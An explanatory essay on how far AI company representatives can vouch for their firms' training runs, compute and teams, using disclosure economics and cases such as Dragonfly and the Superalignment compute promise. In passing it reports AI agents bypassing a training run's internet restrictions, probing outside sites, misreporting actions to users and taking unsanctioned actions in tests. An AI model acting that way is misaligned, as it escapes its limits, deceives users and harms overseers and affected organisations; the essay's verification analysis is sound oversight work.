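# Can AI companies' representatives vouch for all their teams and computing power?

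## What a company representative is asked to vouch for

Companies that build large AI models regularly tell governments, auditors and the public which models they have tested, which they have held back and what work they have stopped. The representative who speaks or signs for the company is usually a head of safety, a chief executive or a compliance officer. A large developer's activity extends well beyond what any one representative supervises, because other teams also train models, other organisations run copies of them, and some of the computing takes place in data centres that another firm owns. How far a representative's statement can be trusted therefore depends on what it covers and what the representative could find out.

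In late September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped a training run after one of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got around the run's internet restrictions. OpenAI then made the very broad claim that it had decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Before ending the pause, OpenAI said, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. The company gave a looser condition in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), where it said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".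 An outsider could in principle check whether a particular gap is closed, but only OpenAI can report how confident it is.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier, on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The length of the pause depends on the start date. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 11 days, which runs from the day of the incident, 20 September. OpenAI stopped only one run that day. The Los Angeles Times dates the decision to pause more widely to Friday 25 September, six days before the restart.

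### What a signer would have to know

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Developers usually begin with pretraining on a very large body of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Inference means running a model to get output from it, for example for a paying customer or a researcher at the company. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it.

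Suppose an official had put the September statement in front of OpenAI's head of safety and asked for a signature. An honest signer would need answers to at least these questions:

- Which models are the "most capable" ones, and does the term include their variants and half-trained versions?
- Which teams can start a job on any of those models, and what has each team started?
- Where is every copy of the weights, including copies outside the company?
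- Which clusters (groups of linked chips) could run those copies, and who controls the rented ones?
- What counts as tool use, "defined broadly"?
- From what hour is the claim true, and who will say when it stops being true?

An earlier, smaller pause gives some idea of how messy the answers are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI assessed jobs that could execute code or reach the internet individually before letting them restart. Some of the work on its then unreleased Astra model already met the new security standards, while a significant number of other jobs were waiting to be moved to safer environments.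 Each job had its own status, and the long list of jobs changed as engineers worked through it.

In November, after the September pause was over, OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central system that tracks inference jobs across its research infrastructure. This improves what a signer could look up, but Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system covers research, while the infrastructure that serves customers has separate controls. Raj also notes that OpenAI describes its research workloads as decentralised and frequently changing. A pretraining run might not appear in the system either, because the system tracks inference and pretraining need not use output from a finished model.

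Outsiders have no such register, and they mostly try to count computing power because weights and code are files that can be copied with little visible trace. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and the chips need buildings and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* puts one Ohio project that the company has joined at about 8 gigawatts. Seeing what the chips are doing is much harder. The same hardware can train a model or serve one, and reinforcement learning blurs the line further because the model has to generate large amounts of output to learn from. One proposed answer is compute accounting, which means adding up verified uses of a set of chips and comparing the total with what those chips could have done.

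Outsiders have even less to go on when a company uses a model only internally, because there is no product to examine. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that their companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some of them might never reach the public.

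### Rings of control

It helps to picture the company's boundary as a set of rings around the representative, with authority weakening from one to the next.

The narrowest claims a representative is asked to vouch for are about their own team. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in late September that a model called GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for release. This was a different model from the one behind the pause, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Her claim is about one named model and a set of observed faults, such as misreporting its actions to users. Her staff report to her, so she can ask them for the results. In the same statement, Jain also spoke for people outside her team when she said that the company was committed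 to making the model safe both in its own testing and in users' hands.

Those people are in the second ring, the company's other teams. Safety work alone can be split among several teams. In October 2023, OpenAI described three: Safety Systems, Superalignment and the new Preparedness team. A title like Jain's does not suggest that the researchers who train models or the engineers who run the clusters report to her. Several teams also share the power to stop work. Under the August rules that Help Net Security describes, a serious alert goes to safety, security and research teams, all of which are expected to pause the activity if they cannot quickly rule out a real violation. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access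 and later restored part of it. A representative who had vouched for that model based only on the evaluations would have been honestly mistaken.

The next group is the company's affiliates, which are legal entities that control the company, that it controls, or that share a parent with it. For example, Alphabet owns both Google, which houses the Google DeepMind laboratory, and Waymo, which trains models for self-driving cars. Waymo's engineers report to Waymo's managers. A safety lead at Google DeepMind who says "we are not training such a model" has to decide whether "we" includes Waymo's engineers, and a listener cannot tell from the word alone whether it does.

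Partners with rights to a company's models are outside its corporate family. The best-known case is Microsoft. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board, on which the two companies together approved any decision by either of them to deploy a model above a certain capability. Microsoft could therefore deploy such models itself, and because nobody there reported to OpenAI's safety lead, the board substituted for a reporting line. The board did not cover decisions about what to train, so someone who saw all of its business could have vouched for both companies' releases but would have had no basis for saying what either was training. That arrangement is three years old, and a representative signing today would have to start from the current contract.

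Contractors and outside testers also run the models. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in its own cyber tests and found that the model had taken two unsanctioned actions. UK AISI's staff answer to the British government. OpenAI learns what happened in such a test if the tester notices and passes it on. The word "evaluation" in the September pause might well include tests like these, but the wording is ambiguous.

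The outermost ring consists of hosts, the outside firms that own or run the data centres where a developer uses computing power. OpenAI built its research infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024), a short third-party summary of what OpenAI had published that June. That put Microsoft in two rings, as both partner and host. A host's employees report to the host, not to the developer. They can see how many chips a customer rents and how much power those chips draw, but normally much less of what the customer is computing. Unlike the inner rings, this one offers a regulator records that the developer's representative does not write, because the host keeps its own.

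### Correct and complete

Suppose OpenAI gave an inspector a list meant to include every job running on its most capable models. Let $D$ be the set of declared jobs and $A$ the set of actual ones. The list is correct if every job on it is real ($D \subseteq A$) and accurately described, and complete if it includes every actual job ($A \subseteq D$).

An inspector can check that the list is correct by picking entries at random and asking to see them. To check that it is complete, the inspector needs a second source, because the list doesn't show what it omits. That source could be the host's rental records, a meter on the power supply or an employee who knows of an unlisted job.

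Positive and negative claims differ in the same way. "We tested this model" is a positive claim, and one genuine test report settles it, though not whether the test was any good. "No other team is training a larger one" is a negative claim about every member of $A$, so its reliability is limited by the completeness of the list behind it. A single overlooked run makes it false, and the people most likely to know of that run may sit several rings away from the person who signed. The September pause was a negative claim of this kind, that no one in the company was doing certain things with certain models.

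Sometimes the listener knows everything that a company's claim should cover. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, and that they had not verified the fixes. But they had their own list of what they had found, so they could check each item if OpenAI gave them access. Nobody outside the company has a comparable list of its training runs.

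Much of what AI companies now promise is not to do something. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The first promise concerns one very large job, which would be hard to hide from colleagues. The second is harder to vouch for, because it covers what everyone with access to the new model does with it for two weeks, and someone has to judge which of those uses count as building a successor.

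Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more ambitious commitment, in which all the laboratories would agree not to cross a capability ceiling until they can monitor their models better. Each laboratory would then have to claim, continuously, that none of its models was above the ceiling. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that each laboratory uses different data, and that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's capability without changing its perplexity. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. Until the laboratories agree on them, a representative could know about every model in the company and still be unable to say whether any was above the ceiling.

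### How an assurance fails

A representative may lie. The press accounts of the September pause include no allegations of lying. Lying is the failure that penalties are best suited to deter, because a liar knows the truth and can weigh the risk of hiding it.

In a company of this size, a representative seems more likely to give a false assurance out of ignorance than dishonesty. After the September incident, OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The assumption was wrong, and there is no sign that the people who relied on it knew that. Business Standard reports that at about the same time Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was still trying to get a clear understanding from "petabytes of agent activity logs". By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised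 activity tied to its agents. Even if he was honest, Altman could not have vouched in September for what was in logs that nobody had finished reading. The threat of punishment helps here only if it pushes a representative to investigate, which requires records and the authority to demand them from other teams.

The remaining failure is a true answer to a narrower question than the one asked. Someone who heard in August that OpenAI had "paused training" and assumed this included smaller runs would have been wrong. Amodei's announcement has a similar qualification. UA.News found in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale internal research continues. Neither company hid the limit, but a headline or an official's briefing note can easily omit it.

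Read literally, the September statement paused all tool-using inference for the most capable models, which would have cut off paying customers too if the recently released GPT-6 Astra was among them. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a repost from a Beijing business newspaper, reports that the pause applied only to internal research and left ChatGPT and the public programming interface running. It is a weak source, which gives the September document the title of an OpenAI post from August. But OpenAI's October announcement, as quoted in The Tribune, also suggests that the pause was internal, because it says the company had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference". The September sentence does not include the word "internal", and the October one mentions neither pretraining nor evaluation, though OpenAI may have meant the same activities both times. To find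 out, an official would have had to ask about named models between specific dates, and say whether the question covered customers, partners, outside testers and rented clusters.

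## When a signed assurance counts as evidence

An official who had asked OpenAI in September about named models over a fixed period would still have had to decide how much to trust the answers. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a listener should believe someone who knows more and has something to gain. They mostly had salesmen and company managers in mind, but a safety lead answering a regulator is in a similar position.

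### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false, and nobody can check it. Such a statement can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reports only which block contains the truth.

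Suppose a company knows how risky its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator will match its precautions to its best guess of the score, and the company would like them 10 points lighter. The regulator can't take exact scores at face value, because a company at 60 would then report 50. But it can believe a cruder report of "low" for scores below 70 and "high" for scores above. It then sets precautions at 35 or 85, the midpoints of the two blocks. A company at exactly 70 would like precautions at 60, which is equally far from both, so companies on either side of the line have no reason to misreport. If the company wanted precautions only 1 point lighter, it could credibly divide the scale into as many as seven blocks. If it wanted them 25 or more points lighter, the regulator could learn nothing from its report.

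Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything when the two sides have common interests, but talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

The interests of AI companies and governments partly overlap. Both would lose from a catastrophic accident, so a company has some reason to warn of one. But a company would deny that any other team is training a larger model whether or not it had an undeclared run. It would want the official to believe the denial just as much in either case, and would use the same words. An unsigned denial that nobody can check should therefore barely change the official's mind.

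### A price for being wrong

A speaker can gain credibility by agreeing to pay if the statement turns out false. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply this idea to AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down or fail to make good on a promise or threat. They describe four kinds:

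- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** fall at the start, as when someone builds large testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall later and keep falling, as with tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs** also fall at the start, but the sender can recover some of them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

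Anthropic's announcement that it would postpone its next pretraining run was mostly an example of tying hands, because Amodei put the company's reputation behind a date. A certification that carries penalties is another example. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places two families of theory at the ends of a continuum. In one, a speaker can lie freely, and in the other, a speaker can withhold information but not lie. A signed statement's position on that continuum depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that someone discovers the falsehood.

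A false assurance is more likely to be caught when it can be checked against other people's records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm supplying the computing power verifies the notification before granting access. A run the developer left out would then go undetected only if the supplier also missed it. The scheme is weaker where the developer owns the data centre, because the supplier and customer are the same company.

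Imbrie, Daniels and Toner caution that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. An official might consider a week of bad headlines a serious punishment even though the company has already budgeted for it.

A bigger difficulty in applying costly signals to certifications is that the signer may be wrong about the facts, such as whether another team is running an undeclared job. Costly signals work well for intentions, which the sender normally knows. But someone who mistakenly believes her company has nothing to hide expects no penalty, just like someone who correctly believes it, so both sign. Raising the penalty helps distinguish them only if it changes what they do before signing. Instalment costs are more useful here because a company that pays for chip accounting gets records that can correct the signer's mistake.

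### Claims definite enough to be false

Nobody can penalise a company for a false assurance unless the assurance is precise enough to be shown false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on whether they are likely to be true. The report, whose 59 authors include several from OpenAI and Google, gives examples of claims a developer might make, including that it will follow the data protocols it has specified and that, broadly, it will act in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the developer's data practices against those protocols, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle the second claim.

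*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the same distinction, using a doctor as an example. A doctor can easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the claim is hard to check because it leaves open what "best" means. His medical school and the number of malpractice suits against him are easy to check. An AI company's statement that "we take safety seriously" is similarly vague, whereas "we ran these four tests on this model before 1 March" is specific enough to check.

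Brundage and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering, the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, which people in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries use. The writer breaks a large claim into sub-claims, explains how the evidence supports each one, and treats anything asserted without justification as an assumption. Take the claim that no other team is training a larger model. It needs at least these sub-claims:

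- The company has listed every cluster that could train such a model.
- Each cluster's register shows every job that ran on it.
- No job in those registers is larger than the declared one.

A safety lead can probably support the third by reading the registers. If she can't support the first, she has to label it an assumption, so the official knows which part of the assurance to test. A label would not have corrected OpenAI's mistaken assumption about internet access in September, but a reviewer would have known to test it.

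A signer with access to all of a company's premises and records could still be wrong about what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even developers find many properties of frontier models hard to verify directly.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose the official asks for a signature and the company declines. Grossman explains when a listener should assume the worst. A seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. He can't lie about the number, because anyone can count the apples afterwards, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says nothing, a buyer reasons that there can't be three apples, since the seller would have said "at least three" and received a better price. The same reasoning rules out every number above zero. It also leads the buyer to take "at least six"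 to mean exactly six, so the seller does best by giving the exact number.

This is the unravelling argument. In a market with many sellers, those with full boxes label them first, which lowers the average of the boxes left unlabelled. Sellers with slightly emptier boxes then have a reason to do the same, and so on until only the empty boxes are unlabelled. Grossman asked whether a law requiring disclosure adds anything to a law against lying. In these conditions it doesn't, because sellers disclose anyway.

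Milgrom reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. But a rational buyer's opinions must be right on average. If they are never too low, they can't be too high either, so the salesman has concealed nothing that matters.

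If AI companies could show at no cost that they had no undeclared training runs, an official could treat a refusal almost as a confession. Milgrom acknowledges that this argument assumes a lot, since the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." An official dealing with an AI company can't check whether its report is complete.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader could treat a company's published safety results the same way. If the company ran 40 tests and published four, the other 36 results were probably no better than the weakest of the four, at least if space was the only reason for leaving them out.

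A company's silence is often hard to interpret. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers pay nothing to disclose, while an AI company may have trade secrets to protect. CDT (2025), a digital-rights group based in Washington, points out in comments on a draft report for California that companies may see disclosing their models' hazardous capabilities as a reputational risk. Audiences can also react differently to the same fact. An investor may be pleased to hear that a model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, while a regulator may be alarmed. A company that says nothing might therefore be hiding a danger from the regulator or a lack of progress from the investor.

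### When the speaker may not know

Grossman's argument fails without a condition he states in passing, that the buyers "also know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His explanation is that investors can't tell whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and look like a manager with no news, because a manager with no news can't prove it.

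Grossman's apple example shows how large the effect is. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers think there is a 75% chance that the seller has counted. A seller who has counted now keeps quiet if the box holds fewer than about 33 apples. A quarter of all boxes belong to sellers who never counted, and these hold 50 apples on average. Another quarter belong to sellers who counted and found fewer than 33, and these hold about 17 on average. Buyers therefore value an unlabelled box at about 33 apples. This is an equilibrium because sellers who have counted gain from silence only if they have fewer than that. If the chance that the seller has counted is 99%, he conceals only counts below about 9. If it is 30%, buyers value an unlabelled box at about 46 apples, close to the 50 they would assume if they knew nothing.

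If a safety lead leaves out a test that her own staff ran, an official can reasonably suspect a bad result, because she must have seen it. Her silence about another team's work is weaker evidence because she may not know the results, and her silence about a rented cluster that she has never had access to is very weak evidence.

Test results can leave a similar gap. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers think slightly too well of the bad product. An AI company whose safety evaluations are often ambiguous could hide bad results in the same way.

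Events sometimes reveal whether a company didn't know something or was hiding it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If managers respond with information showing that things are better than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Suppose a journalist reports a huge undeclared training run, and the next day the company produces three-month-old logs showing that the run was a tenth of that size. The logs help the company's case on size, but they also show that somebody there had known about the run for three months.

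### What a signature is worth

The same uncertainty affects what an official learns when the safety lead does sign. Suppose the official asks her to certify that the company has no training runs beyond those it has declared. Let $p$ be the chance, before she answers, that there is undeclared activity. Let $k$ be the chance that she would learn of it if it existed, and $h$ the chance that she would refuse to sign if she knew. Assume that an innocent company always signs. By Bayes' rule, the chance of undeclared activity after a signature is

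$$\frac{p(1-kh)}{p(1-kh)+(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 imaginary companies have undeclared activity. With $k = 0.3$, the signer learns of it in 30 of those, and with $h = 0.9$ she refuses to sign in 27. The other 73 companies sign, along with all 900 innocent ones. Of the 973 signatures, 73 are false, or 7.5%. A signature therefore lowers the official's estimate of the chance that a company has undeclared activity from 10% to 7.5%, which isn't much for a formal statement by a named person.

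A harsher penalty would mainly raise $h$, while better registers and more authority over other teams would raise $k$. This table gives the chance of undeclared activity after a signature, again starting from 10%:

| | Signer would learn of 30% of undeclared activity | Signer would learn of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A signer who knows refuses 20% of the time | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Refuses 90% of the time | 7.5% | 2.1% |
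| Always refuses | 7.2% | 1.1% |

When the signer sees little, making her perfectly honest lowers the figure only from 7.5% to 7.2%. Letting her see 90% of what goes on, with no change in honesty, lowers it to 2.1%. Penalties can still be useful, as the top row shows. A signer who sees nearly everything but usually signs anyway offers almost no reassurance, and a penalty there would help a great deal. How much the signer sees and how honest she is count equally in the formula, because a signature multiplies the odds of undeclared activity by $1-kh$. Penalties look weak in the middle row only because the signer is already honest but sees little, which seems the more likely situation at a large AI company.

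Having the same person sign every quarter helps less than four independent checks would, because someone who can't see a rented cluster in January probably can't see it in April. If each signature came with a new, independent 30% chance of discovering the activity, four would bring the figure down to 3.1%. If she misses the same things every time, it stays at about 7.2% however often she signs. A second signature from the manager who runs the rented clusters would be more useful than another from her.

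### Whether penalties make signers look harder

So far the example has treated $k$ as fixed, but people decide how much a signer gets to see, and penalties may influence them.

The case for penalties is that they make signers demand more evidence. A safety lead who risks a fine or prison has a strong reason to ask for the job registers, visit the clusters and collect signed statements from the heads of other teams. She has some leverage because the company needs her signature. US law already puts executives in a similar position by imposing criminal penalties for false financial certificates. If a penalty raised $h$ from 0.9 to 1 and also led the company to raise $k$ from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of undeclared activity after a signature would fall to 5.3%, mostly because of the increase in $k$.

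The opposing argument is that a penalty can discourage people from investigating what they sign. Suppose the law punishes only people who knew that what they signed was false. The safety lead loses 1 unit if she refuses to sign, through lost goodwill and perhaps a lost job, and an expected 10 units in punishment if she knowingly signs a falsehood. She thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong. If she investigates thoroughly, she has a 10% chance of finding it and having to refuse, an expected loss of 0.1. If she doesn't investigate, she can sign in good conscience and lose nothing. The company may be just as happy, because it gets its signature. A little of this avoidance is enough to undo the benefit of a penalty. If $h$ rises from 0.9 to 1 but $k$ falls from 0.3 to anything below 0.27, the official learns less from a signature than before. At $k = 0.2$, the chance of undeclared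 activity after a signature is 8.2%.

Which argument holds depends largely on what the law punishes. Suppose it punishes any false statement, whatever the signer knew. The same safety lead then faces an expected loss of 1 if she doesn't look (a 10% chance of losing 10) and 0.1 if she looks thoroughly, so she looks. Grossman's warranties have a similar effect. When quality is too expensive to check, his seller promises to pay if something observable happens, such as the car breaking down. An AI company could likewise agree to pay if a host's records later revealed an undeclared run, even one the company hadn't known about.

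Strict liability may also lead careful people to refuse to sign even when nothing is wrong. Suppose half of the signers who have found nothing refuse out of caution. With $k = 0.3$ and $h = 0.9$, a signature now lowers the chance of undeclared activity from 10% to only 7.8%, and a refusal raises it to only 12%. A refusal proved guilt when innocent companies always signed, but it is now nearly uninformative. A lawmaker might prefer to punish people who failed to make reasonable enquiries, which preserves the incentive to look while protecting those who looked but missed something. California's law has a good-faith exception, and its effect on signers will depend on how much enquiry good faith requires.

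Even a diligent signer relies on what other people tell her. Brundage and colleagues argue that employees can help identify unsafe practices only if they are well informed about the scope of their organisation's AI work, feel comfortable raising concerns and have managers who take those concerns seriously. A penalty that applies only to the safety lead does little to encourage a report from an engineer on another team who notices an odd job on a cluster and doesn't know that someone has certified that no such job exists.

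An official can also ask about $k$ directly. The safety lead may not know whether an undeclared run exists, but her company knows which registers she can open and which team heads have to answer her. It can easily show this to the official, though it may want to keep some details of its systems confidential. Grossman's condition, that the listener knows the speaker has the information, therefore holds much better for the signer's access than for undeclared runs. If a company offers a certification but won't say what the signer checked, the official can fairly assume that she checked very little.

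## Cases in which companies did not know, or misreported, what was being done

How much a signer can find out depends partly on whether her colleagues want her to know. People at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reportedly kept a project or a product test from those responsible for checking it, or let a public promise lapse without saying so. In several cases from 2026, AI agents did things that nobody at the company knew about until later.

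### Google's Dragonfly project

In 2016 a handful of Google executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google's legal, privacy and security teams had to review every new product before launch. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes the Dragonfly review, drawing on accounts from four people who worked on the project. Three still worked at Google and spoke anonymously. The fourth, Yonatan Zunger, had worked at Google for 14 years and was responsible for producing the privacy review in early 2017.

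Zunger and the other privacy and security staff, six to eight people in all, planned to check whether the system would be secure against hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether users might accidentally reveal information about themselves. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, heard about these plans at a meeting. According to Zunger, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

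The four sources said that Beaumont and other executives shut privacy and security staff out of key meetings. Zunger added that managers kept the project's teams apart and discouraged them from talking to each other except through Beaumont's staff, even about technical issues. Two sources said that Google's leaders often discussed Dragonfly only aloud and took no notes in high-level meetings, to leave less of a paper trail. A later auditor with full access to Google's files would have found little about those meetings.

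Zunger's group still wrote a privacy report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to take part in their policing and surveillance, and that the company would find it very hard to refuse. Zunger wanted to present this to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in late June 2017, but nobody had told him or the security team, and he believed this was deliberate. He left for a start-up and later said that the project as it then stood "was not something I could sign off on in good conscience."

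An official who had asked Zunger for a signature would have learned a lot from his refusal, but asking someone more senior might have worked less well. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told employees in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until The Intercept exposed it that month. Beaumont, however, had told project staff that Brin had informed Chinese officials that he wanted to return to the market. The staff had instructions not to discuss the matter with Brin. One source guessed that Brin knew "very little" because Beaumont had made sure of it. If that guess is right, a founder of the company could have honestly denied the existence of a project that a few hundred of its 88,000 employees knew about.

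Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) notes that Sengupta mentioned having worked on Dragonfly but not that he had a leading role in it. That role made him well informed but hardly neutral. Zunger wasn't neutral either, since he said he would probably have resigned in protest if he hadn't found another job. The claim that reviewers missed key meetings seems the most reliable part of the story, because all four people made it and Google could have used its own calendars to refute it.

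Pichai's public comments were misleading in a different way. In October 2018 he called Dragonfly an "experiment" and said it was unclear whether Google "would or could" launch it. This confused project staff, because managers had told them to be ready for a launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. Pichai's words may have been literally true, since a launch needed approval from Beijing that Google didn't have, but a listener would probably have thought Dragonfly was much further from finished than it was.

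On 17 December 2018 The Intercept (2018) reported another dispute, this time over Dragonfly's access to data from 265.com, a Chinese website that Google owned. Executives had again withheld important information from the privacy team. According to Huang, who relayed The Intercept's findings in the South China Morning Post, the team's complaints forced Google to shut down a data analysis system that the search engine depended on, and the company had in effect suspended the project. The privacy team apparently had enough influence to stop the work once it found out about it.

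### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Madhyamam, an Indian outlet relaying a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

It is unclear who at OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI advised against the test. Perhaps the advice came from staff who didn't tell the leadership, or perhaps one of the two claims is wrong. OpenAI's board seems to have been the last to find out. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter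 Keach Hagey, also says Altman failed to tell the board.

Hagey also reports that, in the same winter, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who later co-wrote the CSET brief on costly signals, found out that it had approved only one. Altman may have been careless, misinformed or dishonest, and the episode alone doesn't show which. But the safety board knew what it had approved, so a director could have checked his claim by asking for its decisions.

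Microsoft's public statements about its Indian tests changed over time. Some evidence of the tests was public from the start. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's own support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and they don't show which model produced them. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023, after the new Bing had alarmed some of its early users, that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 on "earlier models". A reader of that statement would have had no reason to think of GPT-4.

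In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had set up the joint board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation required them, and had used them for "several frontier models, including GPT-4" (Microsoft, 2023). This may well be true, because the board did review GPT-4 at some point. But an official could easily have taken it to mean that nobody outside the two companies had used GPT-4 before the board approved it. It would have been better to ask whether either company had ever deployed a model before the board finished reviewing it.

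A former OpenAI employee disclosed the Indian test. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The New York Times that it had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had. Shaw may have been repeating what a product team told him. Madhyamam's second-hand account places the correction after the New Yorker's investigation, so the date is less certain than the correction itself.

The test may have done little harm. According to AIChief, a weak source, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model posed no significant risk. She was more concerned about the precedent, because she wanted companies to have safety processes they reliably follow before the technology becomes more powerful.

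### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received anything close to that share.

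One of them said that OpenAI had never given the team a clear way of calculating the 20%. The promise could have meant at least three things:

- The team would have a fifth of those chips throughout the four years.
- It would have a twentieth of them each year, which adds up to 20% over four years.
- It would have 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

If the sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise on the first reading. On the second, the answer depends on exactly how much computing power the team received, and Kahn's sources gave no figure. On the third, nobody could have shown before 2026 that OpenAI was behind schedule, and by then the team had been gone for two years. The wording also doesn't specify whether safety research by other teams would count. Any certification that "we are meeting our 20% commitment" would have meant very little without a definition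 of the commitment.

The people involved seem to have had the information they needed. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, so someone there could have compared the team's allocation with the public promise at about three quarterly reviews. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between reviews. The sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the others who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

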